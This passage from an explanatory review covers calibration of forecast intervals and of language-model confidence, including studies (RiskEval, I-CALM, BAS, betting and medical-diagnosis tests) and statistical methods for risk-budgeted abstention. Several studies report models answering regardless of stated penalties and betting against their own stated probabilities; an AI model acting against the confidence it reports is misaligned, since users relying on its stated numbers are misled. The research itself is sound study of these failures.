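The averaged forecasts earned the most in both markets, which O'Connor and colleagues present as evidence of the forecasts' practical value. Among the other methods, though, a better score didn't reliably mean more profit. Split conformal adjustment had the second-best day-ahead score but the lowest profit, and SPCI had the worst balancing score but the second-highest profit. Quantile regression failed on day-ahead coverage, yet earned only 1.5% less than the best method. The interval score counts every hour equally, while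 a battery trader's profit depends on the few hours chosen for buying and selling.

### When prices change character

Balancing prices in the Irish data had almost the same average as day-ahead prices but varied far more, with a standard deviation of €65 per MWh against €37. Yet coverage of the 80% intervals was closer to target in the balancing market. High volatility doesn't spoil calibration if past errors reflect it, because the method then produces wider intervals. Calibration suffers when prices stop behaving as they did in the data the method learned from, a change forecasters call drift. O'Connor and colleagues list sudden market shifts as a weakness of their methods but don't report coverage before and after one.

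In the 14-model test, a correction learned from randomly chosen periods reduced the pooled calibration error by 67%. The reduction was only 37% when the correction was learned from the earliest fifth of each record and applied to later periods, as it would have to be in real use.

One response is to set the margin from a moving window of recent errors. Lipiecki and Weron's linear model uses the past year. If its errors follow a normal distribution and their spread suddenly doubles, coverage of its 80% intervals drops to 48%. After a month it is only 50%, because eleven-twelfths of the window predates the change. Coverage reaches 66% after six months and returns to 80% after a full year. A 30-day window would recover in a month, but it contains so few errors that its true coverage would typically be about 7 percentage points away from 80% even in stable times, compared with 2 points for the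 one-year window.

Another response is to adjust the width after every outcome. For an 80% interval, the forecaster could widen the range by €4 after each miss and narrow it by €1 after each hit. Over N forecasts, the width then changes by

4 × misses − hits = 5 × misses − N

and rearranging gives

share of misses = 0.2 + (change in width) / (5N)

If the interval ends up €20 wider after 200 forecasts, exactly 22% of outcomes were misses. The equation holds however prices behave, so long-run coverage must approach 80% unless the width grows or shrinks without limit. But the rule reacts only after a miss, so it can't protect a trader on the first day of a crisis. The rule can also reach 80% coverage with intervals that are too wide on calm days and too narrow on difficult ones.

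### Large models or ranges in words?

The pretrained time-series models show that large models needn't be overconfident. Several were reasonably calibrated on data they had probably never seen, and bigger versions weren't consistently worse. In the German price test, Moirai's calibration error was 7.6 points for the small version, 4.7 for the middle version and 6.2 for the large. These models have at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models. But size doesn't seem to cause overconfidence in language models either. On population statistics, Claude Opus 4.5 had much better coverage than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

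Asking for a range in words probably accounts for part of the problem. In FermiEval, the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals was much closer to 90% when the researchers built them from its token probabilities than when the model wrote them out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Sundial and Chronos-Bolt write no words and their intervals were also far too narrow in some tests. Newer language models write their ranges in words, yet their 80% intervals had close to 80% coverage in Vivalt's test of economics trials.

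The tasks also differ. A time-series model receives a long history of the quantity it forecasts, which shows how much that quantity varies, but a language model asked about the weight of all the ants on Earth has nothing comparable. A tester could separate the effects of task and wording by giving a language model the same price history that Chronos-2 receives, asking it to write the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, and scoring both models' quantiles against the 28-day baseline. Neither Adler and colleagues nor Lipiecki and Weron included a language model in their comparisons.

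Until someone runs that test, the most likely explanation is that overconfidence depends mainly on whether training, or a later correction, has compared a model's ranges with outcomes like the ones it now has to forecast. Time-series models get that comparison throughout pretraining, but they still become overconfident when a long horizon or a change in the market means they must forecast outcomes unlike those their ranges were compared with.

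## Whether language models act on the confidence they state

In the energy markets, a trader or grid operator received the forecast and made the decision. Language models increasingly do both the forecasting and the deciding. A chatbot decides whether to answer a question or say it doesn't know, and an AI agent decides whether to take a step. If a model states 60% confidence, that number should affect what it does next. Researchers disagree about whether it does. In some tests, models keep answering however large the penalty for a mistake, while in others their choices roughly follow the probabilities they state.

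### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

A decision threshold is the probability above which acting, or answering, has the lower expected cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the answer has probability c of being right, the expected score from answering is

c − λ(1 − c)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when

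c > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4 points, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it can expect 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

Other decisions depend on an event in the world. A college, for example, may want to offer extra support to students who are likely to drop out. Supporting a student who would have stayed anyway is a false alarm, and failing to support one who then drops out is a miss. If p is the probability of dropping out, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × false-alarm cost, and holding back has an expected cost of p × miss cost. Acting is cheaper when

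p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a false alarm costs 100 and a miss costs 1,000, the threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. For a student with a 20% chance of dropping out, the expected cost is 80 with support and 200 without it. For a student with a 5% chance, the expected cost is 95 with support and 50 without it, so the college should not offer it.

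The first rule is a special case of the second, in which a wrong answer is a false alarm that loses λ points and withholding a right answer is a miss that gives up 1 point. The formula for the wind farm's best quantile has the same form. Both rules assume that the probability is correct. If a model states 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, following the rule makes it answer at a penalty of 10 and lose an average of 2.3 points per question.

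### Penalties that barely change behavior

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3-Flash, three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed the model to abstain and asked for a numerical confidence.

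The penalties ran from 0.1 to 100, so the threshold for answering rose from 0.09 to 0.99. A model that acted on its confidence should have answered almost everything at the lowest penalties and very little at the highest. Instead, the models almost never abstained, even at high penalties. Their average confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

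To compare scores across penalties, RiskEval divides them by 1 + λ and calls the result normalized utility. For a model that answers every question, this works out as

(accuracy − λ(1 − accuracy)) / (1 + λ) = accuracy − λ / (1 + λ)

or accuracy minus the threshold. A model that always abstains gets zero. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything needs more than 99% accuracy to do better than one that answers nothing.

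Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping each model's answers and stated confidence but counting an answer only if its confidence was above the threshold. The table shows average normalized utility for penalties of 10 or more, along with expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Exam: ECE | Exam: own decisions | Exam: outside threshold | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: own decisions | GPQA: outside threshold |
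|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.066 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.089 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.089 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 | 0.259 | −0.289 | −0.019 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.070 | −0.107 | 0.002 |

The largest gain on the exam, GPT-5-nano's rise from −0.688 to −0.004, is little evidence that its stated confidence was informative, because much of the gain came from abstaining often. Its stated confidence there averaged 51%, far below any of these thresholds, so the outside rule must have withheld almost all its answers. All ten models were badly calibrated on the exam, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85, and none reached a score of zero even with the outside threshold. Always abstaining, regardless of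 stated confidence, would have scored zero.

The GPQA results are better evidence that the models failed to use informative confidence. Several models were reasonably well calibrated on GPQA. When the average includes the lower penalties, at which answering can be worth the risk, the outside threshold raised GPT-5-nano's utility from 0.156 under its own decisions to 0.264, which is also better than always abstaining. Gemini-3-Flash had only a small gain, from 0.366 to 0.386.

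An outside threshold can also lower utility if a model is underconfident. On the school mathematics questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% but was right much more often than that. Applying the threshold made it withhold correct answers, and its utility over all penalties fell slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

The prompt may explain some of the reluctance to abstain. It told the model to "provide your best answer", which conflicts with an invitation to say nothing. In a second version, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough, and behavior barely changed, but that version still asked for a best answer. (GPT-5-mini may be a partial exception to the general pattern. Given its low accuracy on the exam, answering everything would probably have scored about −0.7 or worse, so its −0.537 suggests that it sometimes abstained.)

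Verbal confidence might also measure how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026) reached this conclusion from a two-stage abstention experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. If a stated 90% mostly reflects how firmly the model has settled on an answer, it is less surprising that the model then gives that answer.

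### Arithmetic, beliefs and bets

A model that answers too often might be unable to calculate expected value, might overestimate its chance of being right, or might not use that estimate when deciding whether to answer. Three earlier studies help distinguish these explanations.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from 2024. In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the science question with a plain gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, which shows they could do the calculation when it was the whole task.

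Splitting the task into three prompts helped. The first asked for an answer, the second for a confidence and the third for a decision. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 is perfect. Listing all three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement. The split also made models slightly too cautious when the penalty was small. With 4 points for a right answer and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one, the average score across the six models fell from 0.341 to 0.304.

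Language models also fail to act on their estimates when betting. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they showed each model the market odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model's bets matched its stated probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates more often than not. GPT-4o and both Gemini models had bet perfectly on a fair coin.

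A sensible bettor might move its estimate toward the market odds after seeing them, which would justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side. Pal and colleagues also found that better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 across their experiments. With seven models, that figure is very uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that good calibration guarantees good decisions.

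Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found by contrast that models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but that those probabilities were too high. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, chosen so that it could complete about half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Before each one, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after its failures, and its profits rose.

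In the contract experiment, the problem was mostly in the stated probabilities, while in the betting experiment the models acted against the probabilities they stated. The contract experiment was a weaker test of how the models made decisions. Its payoffs never changed, so it couldn't show whether models respond to higher stakes. Barkan and colleagues also estimated each model's attitude to risk from its own choices, which makes those choices more likely to look rational.

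### Beliefs that shift with the stakes

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) separates two errors that can each lead to a bad decision. The paper tests six small open models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 domains such as finance, medicine and education. The dropout decision above comes from this paper.

The researchers first asked each model for the probability of the event without mentioning costs, and averaged five replies. They then presented the same case in a new conversation along with a decision, and asked for both a probability and an action. Each of the 200 cases appeared in eight wordings and with five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91. Some wordings described an intervention or an insurance policy, others a bet, a trade or a choice between a certain and an uncertain payment.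 For a given pair of costs, all eight wordings implied the same threshold, but no prompt stated it.

The first error is changing the stated probability when the stakes change. If a model estimates a 6% chance that a student will drop out, then raises it to 15% after being told that a missed dropout costs 1,000, the cost is counted twice, because the threshold for intervening already includes it. The estimate should stay at 6%. The second error is acting inconsistently with the stated probability, such as intervening at 6% when the threshold is 9%.

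Before training, both errors were large. When models answered directly, mentioning costs moved the stated probability by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between replies. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Step-by-step reasoning reduced such contradictions to 5–8% of decisions for the three most capable models, but they remained common in the smaller ones.

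Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that probability implied. The shift in belief fell to between 2 and 12 points for models trained to answer directly. Models trained to reason before answering made the best decisions. Three of them contradicted their stated beliefs less than 2% of the time on wordings they had seen in training.

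The improvement carried over well to new domains, but less well to new wordings. When training left out a whole type of wording, such as bets and trades, models trained to answer directly still made 16% to 43% of their decisions against their own beliefs. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on the omitted wordings than their untrained versions did with step-by-step reasoning. The trained models had probably learned, in part, to handle particular kinds of text.

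Sometimes no correct decision exists because the prompt leaves out a cost. In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half the cases with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. In those cases, the model had to identify what was missing and make no decision. The best system used one trained model to check whether both costs were present and, if they were, a second to make the decision.

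| System | Correctly identified what was missing, if anything | Wrong decisions when both costs were present | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answers | 11% to 43% | | at most 30% |
| Trained, direct answers | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% | 78% to 94% |
| Two trained models | 85% to 99.7% | 2% to 18% | 88% to 99% for five of six |

This training makes decisions consistent with beliefs, but doesn't make the beliefs more accurate. The training examples did not include real outcomes, so a model that wrongly gives every student a 2% chance of dropping out, and never intervenes, would score perfectly on both errors.

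### How coherent the larger models are

Yamin and colleagues describe frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, as "imperfect but fairly coherent" decision-makers. They cite several earlier papers for this, including the betting study, whose results fit that description poorly. Two papers on medical diagnosis provide stronger support. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

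*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) compared the probabilities that models stated with the actions they chose. A model stated the probability that a patient had a disease, and in a separate conversation it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred. If the stated probability included all the model's information about whether the patient was ill, adding the action should not improve a prediction based on that probability. It did improve the prediction for every combination of model and disease, but usually only slightly. Adding the action reduced the squared error by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In most combinations, the models' actions also shifted toward diagnosing the disease as the stated probability rose.

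These results don't contradict RiskEval, because the prompts stated no costs. A model that answers every question whatever the penalty would satisfy both conditions, since its actions would add no information beyond its stated probabilities and would never move in the wrong direction.

In the second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues did tell the models what costs to assign to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They then worked out which costs best explained the models' decisions. These implied costs usually moved toward the requested ones, but often stopped short or overshot. GPT-5 at high effort came close to the target most often, but its implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings.

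The medical study's result conflicts with RiskEval's, in which models hardly responded to stated costs. The medical study used larger models, which may explain some of the difference. RiskEval used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, not the full GPT-5. The medical prompts also asked about a patient's condition, while RiskEval asked whether the model's own answer was right.

The setting probably matters as well. Without stated costs, models in the May study deferred almost every time in some of the medical tasks, the opposite of what they did on exam questions. Both patterns could come from habits that models learn in training, such as attempting every exam question and referring medical questions to a doctor. If so, stating a cost may not be enough to override a strong habit.

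In the May study, when the decision prompt included the model's own earlier probability, all of GPT-5's decisions at high effort matched a single set of implied costs, up from 75%. But those costs differed from before, and the model deferred less. A user who supplies a probability may therefore get more consistent decisions that still reflect the wrong costs. Asking the model to describe its priorities doesn't solve this, because the costs that models reported explained only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

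### Scoring confidence by its consequences

Users who don't trust a model to decide can ask for its confidence and apply the threshold themselves. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, April 2026) proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how well a range of users would do if each accepted the model's answer only when its stated confidence reached their own threshold.

A user with threshold t faces a penalty of t / (1 − t), which is the earlier formula solved for λ. If the model states confidence s, every user with a threshold up to s accepts the answer and the others score zero. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

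score for a right answer = s

score for a wrong answer = −∫ t / (1 − t) dt from 0 to s = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. A right answer at 99% scores only 0.99, so one mistake at that level cancels more than three right answers. A wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity, so the definition excludes 100% and a tester has to cap the stated confidence just below it.

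The score is proper. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its derivative is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s = p.

The Brier score also has a meaning in terms of decisions. If each user's payoffs are first divided by 1 + λ, as in RiskEval, a right answer is worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Averaging over thresholds then gives s − s²/2 for a right answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one. Over many answers this comes to

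(accuracy − Brier score) / 2

The two scores therefore cover the same users but weight them differently. BAS doesn't scale down the penalties, so a confident mistake counts for much more than under the other score.

Wu and colleagues compared 12 models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1. On medical exam questions, all 12 scored above zero, the score for never answering. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for these models, all 12 scored below zero. Averaged over all thresholds, a user who relied on the models' confidence on SimpleQA would have done worse than one who ignored the models.

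BAS also differed between models with similar calibration error. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium model had almost the same ECE, at 68.1% and 68.8%, and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama's BAS was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26 for Mistral, because more of Llama's mistakes came with confidence close to 100%.

Two simple changes raised the scores. Asking for three possible answers with a probability for each, and using the most likely one, raised Llama's score to −0.25. Recalibration, which replaces each stated confidence with one learned from past answers, raised it to 0.024. But Llama was right on 19.4% of the questions, and stating 19.4% every time would have scored almost as high, at 0.194 + 0.806 × ln(0.806), or about 0.020. Recalibration removed the overconfidence, but the recalibrated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

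An average over thresholds, like an average over quantiles, is only a rough guide for any one user, so Wu and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to the risk levels that matter to that user.

### Paying a model to abstain

Raising the penalty for mistakes is one way to encourage abstention. Another is to reward "I don't know". If a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns g, answering is better when

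c > (b + g) / (a + b)

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which gives a confidence threshold of 0.7 for answering. In the prompt, they stated these payoffs, asked the model for its confidence and added five general principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. The models received no actual points and no training. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

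They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The I-CALM prompt led it to withhold 64% of the answers it would have got wrong, while it still gave 81% of those it would have got right.

Each part of the prompt contributed. GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions when the prompt did not announce the payoffs, and 43% of those answers were wrong. When the prompt did not ask for a confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many right answers.

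Zong and colleagues also announced extreme payoffs, this time without the general principles. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | above 1 | 78% | 68% |

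Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, which agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a clear effect. Answering could earn at most 1 point, so the model should always have abstained, but the figures imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

GPT-5 mini was therefore reacting to the wording of the payoffs, not calculating a threshold from them. A reward of 0.4 for abstaining, with 1 point at stake either way, gives a threshold of 0.7, and so does a penalty of 2.33 with no reward. A model that calculated the threshold would treat the two the same. In a prompt, rewarding abstention seems more effective than raising the penalty, but the size of the reward won't set the threshold precisely.

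The outside threshold remains a strong alternative to I-CALM. When Zong and colleagues ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept as many of the top answers as I-CALM had kept, 32% of them were wrong, compared with 36% for I-CALM. I-CALM did better with the other two models. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM separated right answers from wrong ones 28.7% better on average than the strongest alternative, but this averages a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 78% for a small Llama model.

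### Tests that state their penalties

Models may answer everything because of the way developers test them. Zong and colleagues cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and others, 2025), which argues that standard tests reward guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". With no penalty for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worthwhile. A developer who wants a high score has no reason to train a model to abstain.

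One proposed solution is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions and apply it in the marking. On questions with four options, random guessing scores zero on average if the penalty is a third of a point, and loses points if it is larger. RiskEval suggests that stating penalties would lower the scores of current models without changing their behavior much. The benefit would come from changing what developers train for, and the October experiments on small models suggest that such training can work.

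In those experiments, models trained on some wordings often failed on others, so a test with one fixed penalty and one standard instruction could produce models that abstain correctly only in that test. Varying the penalty and the instruction would make this less likely. Some of the penalties also need to be low, because at penalties of 10 or more a model that never answers can outscore nearly every model in RiskEval. Forcing a guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would expose a model that scores well by abstaining on questions it could answer correctly.

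## Setting a threshold from measured errors

The outside thresholds in RiskEval and BAS need well-calibrated confidence. Users who have labelled cases, meaning past cases with known answers, only need the stated confidence to rank cases, so that higher confidence goes with fewer errors. Suppose these users find that a model is right 80% of the time when it states 97%, and 96% of the time when it states 99%. Someone who needs 95% accuracy can get it by accepting only the answers stated at 99%, even though both stated numbers are too high.

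### A budget for missed cases

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested this approach on automated screening, where a filter either passes an item or holds it back. Passing a harmful item is a serious error, while holding back a harmless one is a nuisance. No person is available to review doubtful items, so the filter holds them back too.

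The measure of risk is the false omission rate, the share of items passed as safe that were not:

false omission rate = harmful items passed / all items passed

If a filter passes 200 items and 10 of them are harmful, the rate of harmful items among those passed is 5%. The user sets a limit on this rate and wants to pass as many items as possible without exceeding it.

System One models are fast models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. Here the score is meant to be the probability that an item is harmful. The study tested four commercial models (including Jev and GPT-6-Luna), a small open model called Kev before and after extra training, and several specialist baselines. Four of the six datasets contained harmful content, and the other two contained search results, where the serious error is discarding a relevant document. Each dataset had between 250 and 1,051 labelled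 cases for choosing the cut-off and about as many for testing it.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing the cut-off. The first assumes the scores are accurate and sets the cut-off equal to the budget, so a 5% budget means passing everything with a score below 0.05. With calibrated scores, this would keep the false omission rate below 5%. The second uses the labelled cases to pick the cut-off that passes the largest number of harmless items while keeping the observed false omission rate within the budget.

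The third, called Learn Then Test, asks for statistical evidence that the true rate is within the budget. Suppose a cut-off would pass N of the labelled cases, K of them harmful, and write α for the budget. If the true rate were exactly α, the probability of seeing K or fewer harmful cases would be

p = Σ C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k), summed over k from 0 to K

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of N. The cut-off passes the test if p is at most 0.1. With a budget of 10% and 100 passed cases, five harmful ones give p = 0.058 and six give 0.117, so the observed rate can be no higher than 5%. With 1,000 passed cases it can be as high as 8.7%.

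Testing all 200 candidate cut-offs this way would let some that are too lax pass by luck. The method therefore tests them in a fixed order, from strict to lax, and stops at the first failure. It can then approve a cut-off that is too lax only if the first such cut-off passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. If no cut-off passes, the filter holds everything back.

The table shows how often the false omission rate on the test data exceeded the budget. There were 47 model-dataset pairs, and each count leaves out those for which the rule found no cut-off or passed no test items.

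| Budget | Scores at face value | Observed rate | Learn Then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 |
| 10% | 22 of 38 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 20 |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 19 of 34 | 3 of 29 |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 20 of 44 | 4 of 34 |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 |
| All | 42.0% | 51.7% | 7.8% |

The observed-rate rule went over budget most often because it puts the cut-off right at the limit, where a little bad luck is enough to exceed it. But it went over by only 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 when scores were taken at face value. In the worst case for face-value scores, 78% of the items that a model scored below 0.05 were harmful.

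Learn Then Test looks slightly better in the last row than it should, because it found a cut-off for only 153 of the 282 combinations of pair and budget, and the rest were probably the hardest. At a 5% budget, it found one for only 10 of the 47 pairs.

Measuring errors can also make a filter less strict. At a 15% budget on one moderation dataset, Jev's face-value cut-off passed 69% of the harmless items, with a false omission rate of 3.3%. The tested cut-off passed 97% of them, with a rate of 12.8%. On the other moderation dataset, the same face-value cut-off gave a rate of 20.8%, which is over the budget, so a user couldn't have guessed from the first dataset whether to loosen or tighten it on the second.

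Good ranking mattered more than good calibration. On one of the search datasets, the extra training made Kev's calibration worse (expected calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.160) but improved its ranking (AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.81). Only the trained version got a tested cut-off at the 15% budget.

A risk budget limits the average risk of the passed items, so some of them can still be very risky. If 900 of the passed items each have a 1% chance of being harmful and 100 have a 50% chance, the false omission rate is 5.9%. That is within a 6% budget, although a threshold derived from costs would usually hold back the 100 riskier items.

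The false omission rate also depends on how common harmful items are. On the second moderation dataset, 67% of the items were harmful, and Jev's tested cut-off at the 15% budget had a false omission rate of 11.7%. It passed about 4% of the harmful items and 67% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of incoming items were harmful, the same cut-off would have a false omission rate of about 0.07%. A filter tested on ordinary traffic could therefore go far over budget if harmful items became much more common, even if it recognized each kind of item as well as before.

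### Three thousand cases without a failure

Budgets of 5% or 10% are too high when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 999 times as bad, passing a group of items is worthwhile only if fewer than 0.1% of them are harmful. Showing that the rate is that low takes many labelled cases, even if none of them turns out to be harmful.

Suppose the true failure rate is r. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

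(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives

r ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no such complication can rule out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 operations without the complication. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing by sampling alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure.

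Each failure raises the number of cases needed:

| Failures seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

In practice 3,000 cases are often too few, because a good system can easily fail once by chance. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, it has a 22% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

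Only cases the filter passes count toward the total. If it passes half of all items, about 6,000 labelled items are needed to get 3,000 that count. On the largest dataset in Messoudi and Mansar's study, even a perfect filter would have passed only about 525 of the cases used to choose the cut-off, enough to show an error rate below about 0.6%. Near-duplicates add little, since the rule assumes cases are independent.

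*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. A test with 520 prompts gives useful evidence about failures that occur 1% of the time, but very little about rarer ones. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of showing no failures on 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance, so a result with no failures hardly helps to tell them apart.

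### Abstention with a guarantee

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses similar statistics to decide when a language model should answer. Its method ranks answers by an uncertainty score, which in the experiments measured how much ten sampled answers to the same question differed in meaning. For each possible cut-off, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers it would accept. It then uses the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the allowed error rate.

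The guarantee covers the error rate among accepted answers. With a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, either that rate is within the budget or the method returns no cut-off. Learn Then Test gives the same kind of guarantee for passed items. Neither method limits how many right answers or harmless items it holds back, and neither guarantees anything about an individual case. Both assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is the exchangeability condition behind conformal adjustment.

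Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on two sets of questions. On commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time when it answered everything. With a 5% error budget, it answered 66% of the questions and was wrong on 4.4% of those. For Vicuna-7B, which was wrong on 41% of all questions, the method found no cut-off at this budget in any of 100 random splits of the data.

The guarantee counts returning no cut-off as a success, so it is weaker for the cut-offs that the method does return. With Vicuna-13B and a 5% budget, the method returned a cut-off in only 14 of the 100 splits, and in those 14, accepted answers were wrong 5.5% of the time on average. When the method rarely returns a cut-off, the splits where it does are often those with lucky calibration data. A 90% guarantee would allow as many as 10 of those 14 cut-offs to be too lax.

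The published algorithm is also less strict than the proof requires. It tries every score in the calibration data as a cut-off and doesn't stop at the first failure, while the proof requires a list of cut-offs fixed in advance and a stricter test for each one. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee needs a fixed list. On the second set of questions, an answer counted as right if it was similar enough to a reference answer, so the guarantee there covers similarity, which may differ from truth.

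As with conformal adjustment, the guarantee applies only to the mix of cases as a whole. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single cut-off exceeded a 10% error budget in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. When they added separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions and kept the mix unchanged, Qwen3-4B stayed within budget in all 500 trials but answered 48% of the questions instead of 85%. Each group also needs at least 29 accepted answers, even if none is wrong, to show an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence.

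### When confidence changes its meaning

Stated confidence can also rank answers well in one subject and badly in another. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it, on topics that the training had left out. (The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as text, while the researchers read it from the trained models' internal state.)

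The trained confidence turned out to mix two signals. On questions close to the training data, it followed the model's accuracy, which the study defines as the probability the model gives to the right option. On more distant questions, it followed consistency, or how strongly the model favors one option over the others. With M options and a probability p for each, consistency is

1 + Σ p × ln p / ln M

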